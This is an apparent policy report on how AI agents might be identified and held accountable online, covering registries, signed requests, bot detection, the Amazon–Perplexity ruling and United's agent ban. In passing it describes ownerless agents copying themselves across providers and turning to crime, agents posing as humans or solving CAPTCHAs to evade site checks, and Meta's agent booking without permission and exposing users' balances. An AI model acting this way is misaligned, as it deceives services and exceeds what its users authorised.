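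In an invented example, a shop has a million customers a year, each worth $5 in profit. A check that drives away 2 percent of them costs the shop $100,000 a year. Without the check, agents use the shop for 20 frauds a year that cause $10,000 of damage each, and victims hold the shop liable in one case out of ten. The shop's expected liability is $20,000 a year, so it won't check. The two costs would be equal if victims won half their cases, or if courts awarded five times the damage.

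Inspections could make up for the low odds of a lawsuit, as the better record of regulated incorporation firms suggests.

It is also unclear what duties a business has when it believes a customer is human. If it is liable whenever the customer turns out to be an agent, it will ask everyone to prove they are human, which breaks the promise to spare people from checks. If it is liable only when it knew, it again has a reason not to find out. A court could choose a middle rule that requires businesses to take reasonable steps to recognise agents. The effect of that rule would depend on how well businesses can recognise them.

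Arbel and colleagues also describe a lighter version that covers only high-risk areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. This seems the better place to start, since banks already have to identify their customers, whether or not the customer uses an agent.

### Agents with no owner

In their registry proposals, Hadfield and Arbel both assume that a person or company is behind each agent. Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, thinks some agents will soon have no one behind them. These agents would earn money, pay for the computers they run on and copy themselves from one provider to another. He considers this inevitable and says banning open-weight models wouldn't prevent it.

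Ball wants every agent, owned or not, to have a permanent identifier, much as an American has a Social Security number. Everyone who deals with an owned agent should be able to see who owns it. Ownerless agents that commit crimes would lose their assets and their access to the legitimate economy. The rest could keep trading, but he would restrict them from buying property or operating machinery.

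Ball would admit ownerless agents because he thinks a complete ban would push them towards crime. He compares such a ban to the American war on drugs, which he thinks made the problems of the drug trade worse. This is reasonable, but it assumes that honest work would pay agents enough to keep them from crime. Ball expects competition to push their earnings from ordinary online jobs down to subsistence level, and he names crime as a better-paid alternative.

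If ownerless agents could register lawfully, people who do own agents could abuse the option. A scammer could register his agent as ownerless so that its credential couldn't be traced to him. Blacklisting the agent wouldn't hurt him much if he could register a copy the next day. To prevent this, the registry could demand a large deposit for each ownerless agent, or businesses could strictly limit what such agents can do.

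Ball also considers blacklisting all the ownerless copies of a model when enough of them misbehave. He expects AI agents to do most AI research within a few years, and the risk of a blacklist would give them a reason to make their successors behave well. The idea fits open-weight models poorly, because their developers can't control how strangers retrain them and a registry can't easily tell which model an agent is running.

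He insists that people must still be able to speak anonymously online, because he thinks a society without anonymous speech has no real freedom of expression. He would end anonymity for people who rent large-scale computing power or order synthetic DNA, but keep it for social media. A website could ask for proof that a user is human without learning the user's identity.

Such proof would also help against agents that pose as humans, because an agent would have none unless a person lent it theirs. But everyone who wants to post would then need some kind of digital identity, and Hadfield and colleagues warn that people will find it a nuisance to keep proving they are not agents. Ball doubts that Americans would trust a federal scheme. He thinks a start-up or non-profit that doesn't exist yet may have to build an identity scheme, with the government as a partner.

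### What a credential proves about a local agent

Suppose the woman with the grocery agent registers it while it runs an unmodified Qwen model. Her computer signs each request with a private key. A valid signature proves that the sender had the key, and if the registry checked her passport, the key is also linked to her. But the signature proves nothing about the model. The next day she could replace Qwen with a version that no longer refuses harmful requests, and the signatures would still be valid.

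The agent's profile doesn't solve this if she supplies the information in it. Otsuka and colleagues similarly point out that a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model, gives no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use matches the description. A hash, a short fingerprint computed from the model file, doesn't help either if she computes it herself, because she can report the hash of one file and run another.

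A service could get better evidence from hardware that the owner can't easily tamper with. In remote attestation, a security chip measures the software as it loads and signs the result with a key that the owner can't extract. The service then checks whether the measurement matches that of a model it accepts. Companies already use a related method to identify programs on their own systems. Otsuka and colleagues note that it proves that a trusted program is running but not what the program will do next. An accepted model may still follow an instruction to write scam emails.

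Hardware could also limit how many identities one person has. Anyone can copy an open-weight model's weights, so one person can run a thousand agents that look like a thousand customers. *Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes tying each agent's identity to hardware for this reason. It is one engineer's experimental draft, and the Internet Engineering Task Force, the standards body he submitted it to, has not endorsed it.

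Even honest companies often make it hard to tell which agent did what. Only 21.9 percent of organisations treat agents as separate identities, according to a figure cited by Otsuka and colleagues. The others let agents use shared keys or credentials meant for humans, so a service that checks an agent's credentials may identify only the company or one of its employees.

### Who would get a credential

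A registry has to decide what to check before it issues a credential. An issuer that checks very little can operate on a huge scale, as Let's Encrypt does with website certificates. Arbel and colleagues report that Let's Encrypt answers more than 4 billion queries a day about whether its certificates are still valid. The table compares minimal checking with two stricter approaches.

| What the issuer checks | What the credential proves | Owner of a local agent | Scammer |
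|---|---|---|---|
| Control of a key | The same key signed earlier requests | Gets one in seconds | Gets a new one after each ban |
| The owner's identity | A named person is answerable | Gets one with the right documents | Needs a borrowed, bought or stolen identity |
| The model or deployer | An approved model or company is involved | Usually gets none | Uses an approved deployer or poses as human |

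Approving deployers would shut out local agents, which have no deployer. Approving models would let some in, but a service would need attestation to confirm that an agent was running an approved model, and the approval would lapse as soon as the owner altered the model. Someone who retrained an open-weight model to handle Welsh legal documents, for example, would have an unapproved model. That person could switch to a large company's agent and lose the privacy of running one at home, or disguise their own agent as a human user. If many honest people disguised their agents, services could no longer treat disguise as a sign of bad intent.

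Checking an agent's owner but not its model seems the best of the three. It lets most people who run models locally keep using services and gives investigators a name, though a business still can't tell whether the agent is safe. Scammers also have to pay for each new identity, but the price must be high to deter them, because a scammer who makes $500 before each ban can pay almost that much for the next identity and still profit.

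### What businesses and registries would learn

An agent that has to identify itself may reveal more than a person who browses by hand. Suppose one user's agent compares divorce lawyers, books a therapist and asks a debt charity for advice. Under Ball's scheme, each service could see whose agent it was. An A-corp would show every service the same number, so anyone who obtained the services' records could connect the visits.

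Arbel and colleagues say that businesses ordinarily needn't learn the owner's name. They compare this to a card payment, where the bank knows who the cardholder is but the shop doesn't need to. But they also say that A-corps "publicly tie AI actions to known humans". If the public can search the register of owners, anyone with the number can look up the owner's name.

The pairwise identifiers that Hadfield and colleagues propose offer the best protection against businesses that compare records. The registry's operator still knows which identifiers belong to the same person. If businesses query the registry at every visit, the operator also learns which businesses that person's agents visit.

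Hadfield and colleagues want clear rules on who may use the registry's data and for what purpose. Such rules depend on courts to enforce them. In a country without independent courts, the police could use the registry to track what citizens do through their agents, which could be most of what someone does online if they delegate a lot.

### What governments have done

Few governments have gone beyond guidance. Otsuka and colleagues looked at the European Union, the United States, China, Japan and Singapore and reported in April 2026 that no jurisdiction had established a liability framework for autonomous agents. The United States had no federal law on AI identity. The EU was requiring digital identity wallets but had designed them for citizens.

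Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed a law that would give agents legal personhood through companies they operate, and Delaware introduced a similar proposal in July, according to Hadfield and colleagues. A new type of company does little to help enforce rules on agents unless other businesses have to check whether an agent belongs to one.

China has gone further and begun issuing identity codes to agents. In June 2026 its market regulator unveiled seven standards for how agents should identify themselves and work together (Cao, 2026, *AI agents get ‘digital ID cards’ under China’s first connectivity standard*). More than 2,000 agents in key industries received the first codes at a conference in Beijing in July (Lin and Zhang, 2026, *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*).

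*AI Enters the "Era of Collaboration"!* (2026), from China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, describes a process in which a registration provider verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials. The provider can later suspend or revoke the credentials. Before two agents interact, each has to authenticate the other. The process resembles the registries American researchers have proposed.

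The standards are only guidance for now, so businesses don't have to refuse an agent without a code. SESEC, a European office that monitors Chinese standards, reports in *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* that the authorities plan to make the identity-code standards mandatory after pilot tests. It warns that all agents operating in China may soon need a code.

The ministry's explanation leaves open what the verification involves and whether a private person can register an agent that runs at home. China's digital plan for 2026 to 2030 also calls for standards on agent identifiers, but Biometric Update's *China looks to bring AI agents into the digital identity rulebook* notes that the plan doesn't yet settle how an agent would prove its authority to act for a user.

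The Chinese authentication step also happens only between agents that follow the standard, so a local agent that uses a shopping site the way a person does would never go through it.

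## Signed and undeclared agents on the open web

Agents that are willing to identify themselves to websites can do so by signing their requests, using a method called Web Bot Auth. Its main promoter is Cloudflare, whose servers sit between its customers' websites and their visitors and filter out attacks and unwanted bots. An agent that doesn't sign its requests and uses an ordinary browser is much harder to recognise.

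### How a site checks a signed agent

Bots and browsers normally send a user-agent string, a line of text that names the software, but anyone can copy another program's string. Some companies also publish the IP addresses their bots use. But a bot on a rented cloud server shares its address range with unrelated users, and buying a dedicated range is expensive. In *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google propose that bots sign their requests instead.

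The woman's grocery agent runs on a Qwen model at home. Her computer generates a pair of keys, keeps the private one and publishes the public one at a web address she controls. When the agent requests a page from the supermarket's site, it adds three lines to the request. One is the signature. Another lists what the signature covers, which key made it and when it expires. The third gives the address of the public key.

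The supermarket's server fetches the public key from that address, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits. It then applies its policy for that address, which might be to serve the page, limit the number of requests or refuse. A network provider such as Cloudflare can do all of this for the supermarket.

Sometimes the server can't tell whether a signature is valid, for example because the key's address is offline. Meunier and Major recommend treating such a request as unverified, not as forged. The site then handles the request as it handled bots before.

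The signature only has to cover the site's domain or the full address of the page, along with the address of the key. If it covers only the domain, anyone who obtains a copy can reuse it anywhere on that site until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. The signature also leaves out the body of the request, where a completed order form would go, unless the agent also includes and signs a fingerprint of the body, so by default a valid signature doesn't prove what the signer ordered.

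If someone steals the private key, the woman can remove the public key from her address, but she then has to wait for each site to refresh its copy. The protocol has no faster way to cancel a key.

The version of 1 September 2026 is a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force and may still change. Vercel, Shopify and Visa had implemented the protocol by October 2025 without waiting for the final standard, according to PPC Land's *Cloudflare unveils registry format for bot and agent authentication*. Edge Network's *Verified AI Agents* describes adoption as still "early and uneven". For example, it reports that Google signs the requests of its AI browsing agent but not those of its search indexer.

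### Can an individual enrol?

Nobody has to approve the woman's key before her agent can use it. In one of the draft's examples, an agent signs with a key that its user, Alice, publishes at her own address. Anyone who can put a file on a secure website can do the same.

Getting a site to trust the key is harder, because few sites will have any record of her address. Most will probably rely on a list that someone else maintains, such as Cloudflare's. As of October 2026, Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires an agent to identify itself reliably, by a Web Bot Auth signature or by one of two older methods based on IP addresses. The agent must also obey robots.txt (the file in which a site sets out where bots may go), keep its request rate reasonable, and not try to get around site owners' preferences.

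The operator applies to Cloudflare through a form and, if rejected, has to contact its support staff to learn why. Cloudflare can remove an agent later, for instance because its traffic doesn't match its stated purpose or its owner has left security holes unpatched.

These rules neither mention private individuals nor exclude them. The first set-up step in Cloudflare's *Web Bot Auth* is generating a key, which the woman can do on her own computer. So she can apparently apply, but it is unclear whether her application would succeed.

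Cloudflare seems to have had companies in mind when it introduced the signed agent category. Cloudflare's *The age of agents* defined signed agents as ones that end users direct and whose infrastructure or remote browsing platform signs their requests. A model on a home computer has no such platform. Agent Community's critical article *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* reported that applicants also had to reach a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removed agents from the list when they became inactive. An agent that orders groceries once a week would presumably send too little traffic to qualify. The two requirements Cloudflare now publishes don't include a minimum, so it may have dropped the threshold or may still apply it without publishing it.

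This is a little perverse, because a home agent is in one respect easier to hold responsible than a commercial one. Cloudflare labels an agent "Direct" if a single operator controls it and "Intermediary" if many users can give it instructions. It warns that a site may trust the company behind an intermediary without trusting all of its users. DataDome, another seller of bot protection, says attackers have used ChatGPT's own infrastructure to attack a website's database. A signature from that infrastructure would have been genuine. Cloudflare is experimenting with passing on information about the end user, but the woman's agent doesn't need this because she is both its operator and its user.

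She could also run the model at home and rent a remote browser from a company that Cloudflare already lists. The company would sign her agent's requests, and sites would admit them because of the company's reputation. She would give up some of the privacy she wanted, since the company could watch what the agent does in the browser, and it could also cut the agent off. That may be acceptable to someone who only wants to avoid sending private documents to an AI company.

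### What a self-made key tells the site

If she signs a request herself, the supermarket learns that somebody who controls a key at her address signed it. According to Meunier and Major, a valid signature "says nothing about who operates the Agent", or about whether the agent is harmless. It also doesn't identify the model.

The supermarket does learn that this is the same agent as last week. It might let the agent place larger orders after fifty without trouble, and it can block the agent's address if the agent starts to misuse refunds. This helps honest agents whose owners want to build up a record.

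A block does little to someone with no record to lose. Meunier and Major accept that an agent can abandon one address and set up another, and say the protocol is meant for honest clients that want to be recognised. The supermarket could discourage fresh starts by putting strict limits on every unknown key, but honest newcomers would face the same limits.

The protocol also gives the supermarket no way to warn other sites. A shared list such as Cloudflare's partly makes up for this, because removing an agent from the list can affect that agent on many sites at once. But this doesn't work against agents that never joined the list.

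The scheme is deliberately weak at tracing people. Meunier and Major discourage keys tied to a particular person, because sites could use them to track that person, and suggest keys that stand for a company or a role. Proposals for agent registries recommend the opposite. The woman could easily end up with the drawbacks of both. Every site would see the same address, so sites that compared logs could connect her visits. Yet the address would lead an investigator to her only if her domain registrar or web host knew who she was.

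### How often sites recognise undeclared agents

Most web requests are unsigned, so a service can't infer anything about a sender from a missing signature. Meunier and Major write that it doesn't show that the sender is automated, human or trying to hide. Telephone carriers face the same problem with unsigned calls.

A site that wants to find undeclared agents therefore has to guess from other evidence, such as the visitor's network address, browser details and movement through the site. Bot-protection companies combine these clues into a score. Some automated visitors are easy to spot. DataDome's *The AI Agent Identity Crisis* describes one that opened 109 product pages in five seconds. An agent buying one pair of shoes has no reason to do that, so it would be harder to detect this way.

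DataDome's article also reports that most websites fail to stop agents with a false identity. DataDome ran the test itself and sells protection against such agents. It sent requests to 698,214 sites with a copy of the user-agent string that ChatGPT uses when it visits a page for a user. The sites could have detected the deception, because OpenAI publishes the IP addresses that such visits come from. Of these sites, 79.7 percent let the request through and 17.8 percent stopped it. DataDome doesn't account for the other 2.5 percent.

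DataDome's test with fake ChatGPT requests doesn't support its conclusion that nearly 80 percent of websites can't tell a legitimate agent from an attacker pretending to be one. Many sites serve their public pages to anyone, so serving a page to a fake agent doesn't show that the site mistook it for a real one. Some of the 17.8 percent that blocked the request may block all ChatGPT traffic, real or fake. To separate these cases, DataDome would have had to send the same sites a genuine ChatGPT request and one from an ordinary browser. Testing a public page also reveals little about what a site would do at the checkout or login page, where it has more to lose.

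The test also doesn't show how often sites miss undeclared agents. It used a program that copies ChatGPT's label, which a site can check against OpenAI's list, while an undeclared agent claims to be a person, and there is no list of people to check. The 79.7 percent is therefore not an estimate for undeclared agents, though it is reasonable to guess that a site that ignores the easier check will miss them too. The test also gives no false-alarm rate, the share of real people whom a site wrongly turns away.

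DataDome also claims that 80 percent of AI agents don't identify themselves properly, meaning they rely on a user-agent string that anyone could copy. One reason it gives is that an agent running on the user's own machine has the user's IP address, so its developer can't publish a list of addresses for sites to check. A signature would work from any address.

Another DataDome study is more relevant, but it covers bots in general. In its 2025 report, 68 percent of media and publishing sites failed to detect even basic bots, and fewer than 2 percent detected both basic and sophisticated ones, according to MediaPost's *Besting the Bots*. If those results are roughly right, most publishers would miss an agent that behaves like a careful reader. However, the sophisticated bots in such a test may differ a lot from an agent in a normal browser, and publishers have less reason than banks to spend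 money on detection.

A better test would send known agents and known people on the same errands at the same sites, and report how many agents the sites caught and how many people they blocked. Researchers would need to repeat it often, because agents and detectors both change quickly.

### Missing agents or checking everyone

The false-alarm rate matters because most customers are people. Edge Network, which sells a tool for telling people from bots, publishes sample code for a site's policy. The code sends signed agents to an interface meant for software, admits other visitors if they score at least 40 on a measure of how human they seem, and blocks the rest. A comment in the code describes the blocked visitors as automation that refused to identify itself, but some of them will be people with unusual browsers.

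The site owner can move the cut-off. Suppose a site has a million visitors, of whom 1,000 are undeclared agents. The rates in this table are invented.

| Cut-off | Share of agents flagged | Share of people flagged | Agents flagged | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30% | 0.01% | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 70% | 0.5% | 700 | 4,995 |
| Strict | 95% | 5% | 950 | 49,950 |

With the strict cut-off, the site catches nearly all the agents, but more than 98 percent of the visitors it flags are people. A shop that refused every flagged visitor would lose almost 5 percent of its customers to stop 950 agents, most of which may only have been there to buy something. Few shops would accept that, so they will tend to choose a lenient cut-off and miss most of the agents. If agents become a much larger share of visitors, a strict cut-off will be easier to justify, because it will catch more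 agents at the same false-alarm rate.

The site could ask the visitors it flags to prove they are human instead of refusing them. A puzzle takes a person only a few seconds, but solving it is poor proof if agents can do it too. MediaPost reports that Jérôme Segura, head of threat research at DataDome, includes getting past CAPTCHAs among the things AI agents now do. Stronger proof would have to come from an identity document or a scheme that confirms a visitor is human without revealing their name. Even with stronger proof, the site would still miss any agent it never flagged.

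To catch those as well, the site would have to check everyone, and many customers would leave, as they did when spam pharmacies demanded photo ID. Honest shops would presumably lose fewer customers, but probably still too many to adopt the check voluntarily. Checking everyone also wouldn't catch an agent whose owner passes the check and then lets the agent use the browser.

A site can limit the damage by checking visitors only where it matters. Prosopo (2026), another bot-protection vendor, advises owners to write rules for parts of a site rather than for types of visitor, and suggests that agents could probably be allowed to read the catalogue but not to use the checkout. This works fairly well for a shop, where people expect to give a name and a card number when they pay. If an undeclared agent buys something through its owner's account, the shop has the owner's details and can trace the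 order without knowing that an agent placed it. The approach works less well on a discussion forum, where the risk comes from posting and many people who post want to remain anonymous.

Sites also affect how many agents declare themselves. Engadget's *United is restricting AI agents from booking flights* reports that businesses including United Airlines, JPMorgan Chase and Amazon restrict or block agents. A site that bans all agents will refuse one that signs its requests, while an undeclared agent has some chance of getting in. Cloudflare offers customers on every plan a ready-made setting for agent traffic, so site owners can easily block agents that identify themselves. Owners of local agents have a reason to sign only if sites treat signed agents better than undeclared ones, as Edge Network's sample code does.

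### How much traffic comes from agents

Several companies have published figures on agent activity, but the companies count very different things. Uber's figures are the most precise. *AI companies want agents to handle your everyday errands* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that Uber's finance chief, Balaji Krishnamurthy, told analysts that agents had placed 500 Uber Eats orders and booked four rides in the week of Halloween 2026. These made up fewer than two in every million of Uber's 320 million trips and deliveries that week.

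DoorDash's chief executive estimated that agents had placed "maybe several hundred orders in total" since they started up. Airbnb takes nearly half a million bookings a day, and its chief executive called the number coming from Meta's agent Muse and another agent, Instinct, "very non-material". These figures are early, since Muse and OpenAI's Dots had only launched in September. Uber's chief executive pointed out that the median customer needs 50 seconds to order a ride, which leaves an agent little time to save.

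Uber can count only the agents it recognises. If undeclared agents had placed a hundred times as many orders as the agents it counted, they would have accounted for about 50,000 of the 320 million, or 0.016 percent, and Uber would have recorded them as ordinary customers. The figures are good evidence that few people use the well-known shopping agents on Uber, but weak evidence about undeclared agents.

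Bot-protection companies count requests instead of purchases, and their numbers are much larger. DataDome reported that in February 2026, Meta's ExternalAgent produced nearly 25 percent of the traffic from the top AI agents on its network, ChatGPT's user agent 19.1 percent and Meta's WebIndexer 14.3 percent. These figures mix programs that index pages for a company with agents that carry out tasks for a user. The table shows what each figure covers.

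| Figure | What it counts | What it leaves out or mixes in |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: 504 of 320 million in a week | Completed orders and rides that Uber attributes to agents | Agents that Uber took for people |
| DoorDash: several hundred since launch | Orders, by an executive's estimate | Agents that DoorDash took for people |
| DataDome: 19.1 percent for ChatGPT's user agent | Share of requests from the top AI agents on one company's network | Mixes errands with indexing |
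| MediaPost: 2.6 percent in January 2025, 10.1 percent in August | AI companies' crawlers as a share of verified bot traffic at DataDome's customers | Unverified bots and agents posing as people |
| SecurityInfoWatch: 7.9 million | Requests that DataDome caught falsely claiming to be ChatGPT | False claims it missed and agents claiming to be people |

The number of requests agents make is a poor measure of how much they accomplish. The automated visitor that opened 109 product pages made at least 109 requests and may have bought nothing, while an agent that orders dinner appears in Uber's figures once. Totals for all non-human traffic also include search crawlers, feed readers, security scanners and programs that check whether a site is online, all of which Cloudflare categorizes as bots and most of which existed long before AI agents. A network provider's totals cover only the sites that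 use it, and sites that pay for bot protection may attract more bots than others.

Sites could at least count the visitors that declare themselves as agents, though Prosopo says few organisations have done so.

None of these figures isolates agents that run on open-weight models, because a website interacts with an agent's browser, not its model. A signature identifies the address of a key. A user-agent string, if accurate, identifies a product, but the company behind the product can change the model without changing the string. Network addresses don't reveal the model either, because a browser on a home computer may be taking instructions from a closed model on a company's servers, and a request from a data centre may come from an open-weight model that a company hosts for its customers. Even if a site could recognise every agent, its operator would still not know which ones had a developer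 or deployer able to switch them off.

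## Amazon, United and the right to refuse agents

In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI start-up Perplexity over a shopping agent that Amazon had failed to keep out of its store. The case led to the first ruling by a federal appeals court on whether AI agents can legally use a website for their users. A year after the suit began, United Airlines banned outside agents from booking its flights.

### Amazon's case against Perplexity

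Perplexity makes Comet, a web browser that runs on the user's computer. It has an optional agent, the Assistant, which can log into the user's Amazon account, find a product and order it. Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products weren't allowed in the store. The Assistant shopped there anyway. Amazon tried technical blocks and sent a cease-and-desist letter, but neither worked, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026).

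Amazon also wanted the Assistant to declare itself in its user-agent string, and Perplexity refused. According to SCC Online's case digest *AI assistant or user?* (2026), Amazon said this label would let it block the Assistant. The argument for agent credentials assumes that declared agents get better access, but the Assistant would have lost access by declaring itself.

Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 a federal judge in California, Maxine Chesney, issued a preliminary injunction, which barred the Assistant from Amazon's store until the case was over. She found that the shoppers had given Perplexity permission to use their accounts, but that Amazon hadn't. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, had ruled similarly in *Facebook v. Power Ventures*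 (2016). *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, explains that this earlier decision let a platform shut out an outside company even when users had willingly shared their passwords.

About a week later, two Ninth Circuit judges suspended the injunction, according to SiliconANGLE's *Court rules Perplexity’s AI bots can stay on Amazon* (2026). On 4 August, a three-judge panel threw out the injunction. On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to Yona's *Legal Fight Between Amazon and Perplexity Could Shape AI Agent Shoppers*. The court left the panel's ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

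The case then continued in the trial court, where Amazon filed a new complaint in September. It said that Perplexity's own servers contradicted something the company had told the appeals judges (Constantin (2026), *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger (2026), *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed parts of the new complaint but allowed Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to go ahead (Eslinger (2026), *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

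### Whose computer contacted Amazon

The August ruling depended on how Comet works. When a user asks for a pair of headphones, the browser on her computer fetches a page from Amazon, as it would for any shopper. The Assistant takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step, such as clicking on a product, and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries it out in the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon. On the evidence before the judges, Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's.

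The judges took this description largely from the *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026). The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) campaigns for civil liberties online. Mozilla and the open-model group EleutherAI joined its brief.

The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. The judges read "access" as entering a computer system, and "whoever" as a person or company. The Assistant was "a tool, not a person", so it could not have accessed Amazon. Perplexity received screenshots and sent directions, but that alone didn't amount to entering Amazon's system. The user had therefore accessed Amazon, with the Assistant's help. That decided the appeal, so Amazon's objection to the Assistant made no difference. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the outside company's own systems had caused messages to go out on the platform without first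 passing through a user's machine, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026).

The judges also worried about the shoppers. The CFAA is mainly a criminal law, so if Perplexity was breaking into Amazon's computers, its users might be guilty of helping. The judges doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for using a browser, and courts read truly ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

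The judges were also unconvinced by Amazon's evidence of harm. Amazon had argued that the Assistant might not pick the best product or price. The judges thought shoppers would blame the Assistant, which they had chosen to use, and that Amazon had offered little evidence of a security risk. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

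The distinction between Comet and a remote agent is a little artificial. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers, Amazon might have received the same clicks and orders, but the hacking claim would have been much stronger. Wilson Sonsini now advises AI companies to avoid direct connections between their computers and the sites their agents visit.

### What Amazon can still try

The ruling gives agents no right to enter Amazon's store, and Amazon can keep trying to block them. The judges decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win under two anti-hacking laws on the evidence so far. They said the result might change if an AI company had more control over its agent or if its servers contacted the site directly. The claims about iPhones and iPads may matter for this reason, because the reasoning about the user's browser won't protect Perplexity if the Assistant on those devices reaches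 Amazon through Perplexity's own servers.

Amazon could also use other kinds of law. Wilson Sonsini mentions trespass to chattels, which means interfering with someone's property (here, the servers), and the copyright law against bypassing technical locks. The judges noted that Amazon could still restrict access through the terms its users accept.

LinkedIn's dispute with hiQ, a company that scraped LinkedIn profiles, suggests that contract claims can work. The Ninth Circuit held in 2022 that scraping public data wasn't hacking. The trial court then found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and the case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent ban on hiQ, according to *Tool or Intruder?* (2026) by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

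Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, brings up Ticketmaster's 2007 court win against RMG in his comments on McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*. RMG supplied ticket brokers with software for buying tickets quickly. As Goldman understands the facts, the brokers ran the software themselves, but RMG kept helping them, for example by relaying their requests through many network addresses so that Ticketmaster was less likely to block them. He asks whether Ticketmaster could have sued only the brokers under the reasoning in the Perplexity case, or whether Amazon should win against Perplexity on some other legal theory.

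### When there is no supplier to sue

If the woman with the Qwen model at home lets it shop on Amazon through an ordinary browser, the screenshots never leave her computer, and no company's server chooses the next click. It is even clearer than with a Comet user that she is the one accessing Amazon. Alibaba published the model but doesn't see or direct her shopping, so Amazon would find it very hard to hold Alibaba responsible for her visit.

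The people who wrote her agent software would also be poor targets if they only published the code. Amazon would have a better case against a company that sold owners of local agents a changing supply of network addresses to get around Amazon's blocks, because that company would be doing what RMG apparently did.

Otherwise Amazon can act only against the woman herself. She is logged in, so if Amazon recognises the agent, it can close her account without going to court. A lawsuit would rarely be worth the trouble, because damages for breach of contract normally depend on the loss, and an agent that buys headphones and pays for them causes almost none. hiQ, by contrast, was a company whose business depended on LinkedIn's data.

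A contract does even less against a thief whose agent logs into a stranger's account, because he doesn't care whether Amazon closes that account. Anti-hacking law should still apply to him, since neither the account holder nor Amazon has let him in, and under the August reasoning he is the one who accessed Amazon. But the police still have to find him, and he won't have shown Amazon a credential with his name on it.

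### United's ban

On 11 November 2026 United announced that AI agents could no longer book its flights without its permission. It was the first major US airline to impose such a ban, according to Colhoun's *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings*.

United's terms for its website and app now require written permission before an automated agent may use either. Its contract of carriage, which a passenger accepts with the ticket, now prohibits AI agents from making or changing bookings, servicing tickets or buying related products. According to Travel Noire's *United Airlines Bans Unauthorized AI Agents From Booking Flights*, the ban includes assistants that work under the traveller's supervision. Colhoun reports that it also covers browser extensions and built-in browser features that act for the customer. Ordinary browsers, search engines and accessibility tools are unaffected,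 and a traveller may still ask a chatbot to compare fares and then book the flight herself.

Agents could easily have got round a ban that covered only United's own site, so United extended it to travel agencies and comparison sites. It bars these businesses from letting outside AI agents book United flights for customers, and they need its permission even to use their own AI tools for this. Few websites have this much control over other sellers. An agency that ignores the rule could presumably lose the right to sell United tickets, which gives United a hold a bit like Visa's over the banks that served spam merchants. A customer refused in one place should therefore meet the same rule elsewhere, which limits displacement. But the agency has to recognise the AI agent, and if it earns money on each sale, it has less reason than United to check carefully.

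The main penalty is losing the booking. Cross (2026), in *AI Booking Agents Banned by United Airlines*, says that United has reserved the right to cancel, without notice, reservations that break the rule. United will honour bookings that agents made before 11 November. Travel Noire cites a Wall Street Journal report that United had detected relatively few agent reservations, so the airline may not have many to cancel.

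The threat of cancellation could deter ordinary travellers even if United catches very few agents. Suppose, with invented numbers, that United cancels 1 percent of agents' bookings and that a replacement ticket at the airport costs an extra $900. The expected cost is $9, more than many people would pay to avoid ten minutes of filling in forms. A thief who spends a stranger's frequent-flyer miles has less to lose because he didn't pay for them, although a cancellation would still void a ticket he meant to resell.

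Agents can in principle get permission, but Travel Noire and Colhoun both report that United has no agreement with any provider of outside personal agents.

### Security, middlemen and advertising

A business can refuse agents for reasons unrelated to public safety. The argument for enforcement through counterparties is strongest if the agents that businesses want to keep out are also the dangerous ones.

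United's security concerns are reasonable. Its announcement, quoted in CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, warned that customers who share passwords with agents can expose sensitive information, and that agents may make unintended purchases or spend frequent-flyer miles. Meta employees found similar problems while testing the company's agent, Muse. It had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission and shown what appeared to be other users' bank balances, according to press reports cited in Biometric Update's *Indicio*. Meta called these "isolated incidents".

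A local agent avoids part of the risk because its owner doesn't have to give a password to an AI company. But it can still buy the wrong ticket, and a small model on a home computer may do so more often than a large commercial one.

United's regulatory argument supports only part of its ban. Passengers have to declare at check-in that their bags contain no explosives or other banned items, and United says that only a human can do this. That is a good reason to stop an agent at check-in and ask for the passenger, but it doesn't explain why an agent can't buy the ticket beforehand. Travel Noire notes that United hasn't claimed that federal authorities ban all AI-assisted booking.

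United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, gave a commercial reason for refusing agents. "To be honest, I don't want to create another middleman," he said at an event the day before the announcement, according to Engadget. Henry Harteveldt, an airline analyst, told CBS News that United already deals with Google, comparison sites and online travel agencies, and that agents could become an even more powerful intermediary. He added that flight searches cost airlines money and that agents could make a great many. JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said part of airlines' worry is that AI companies will one day want to be paid for bookings, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

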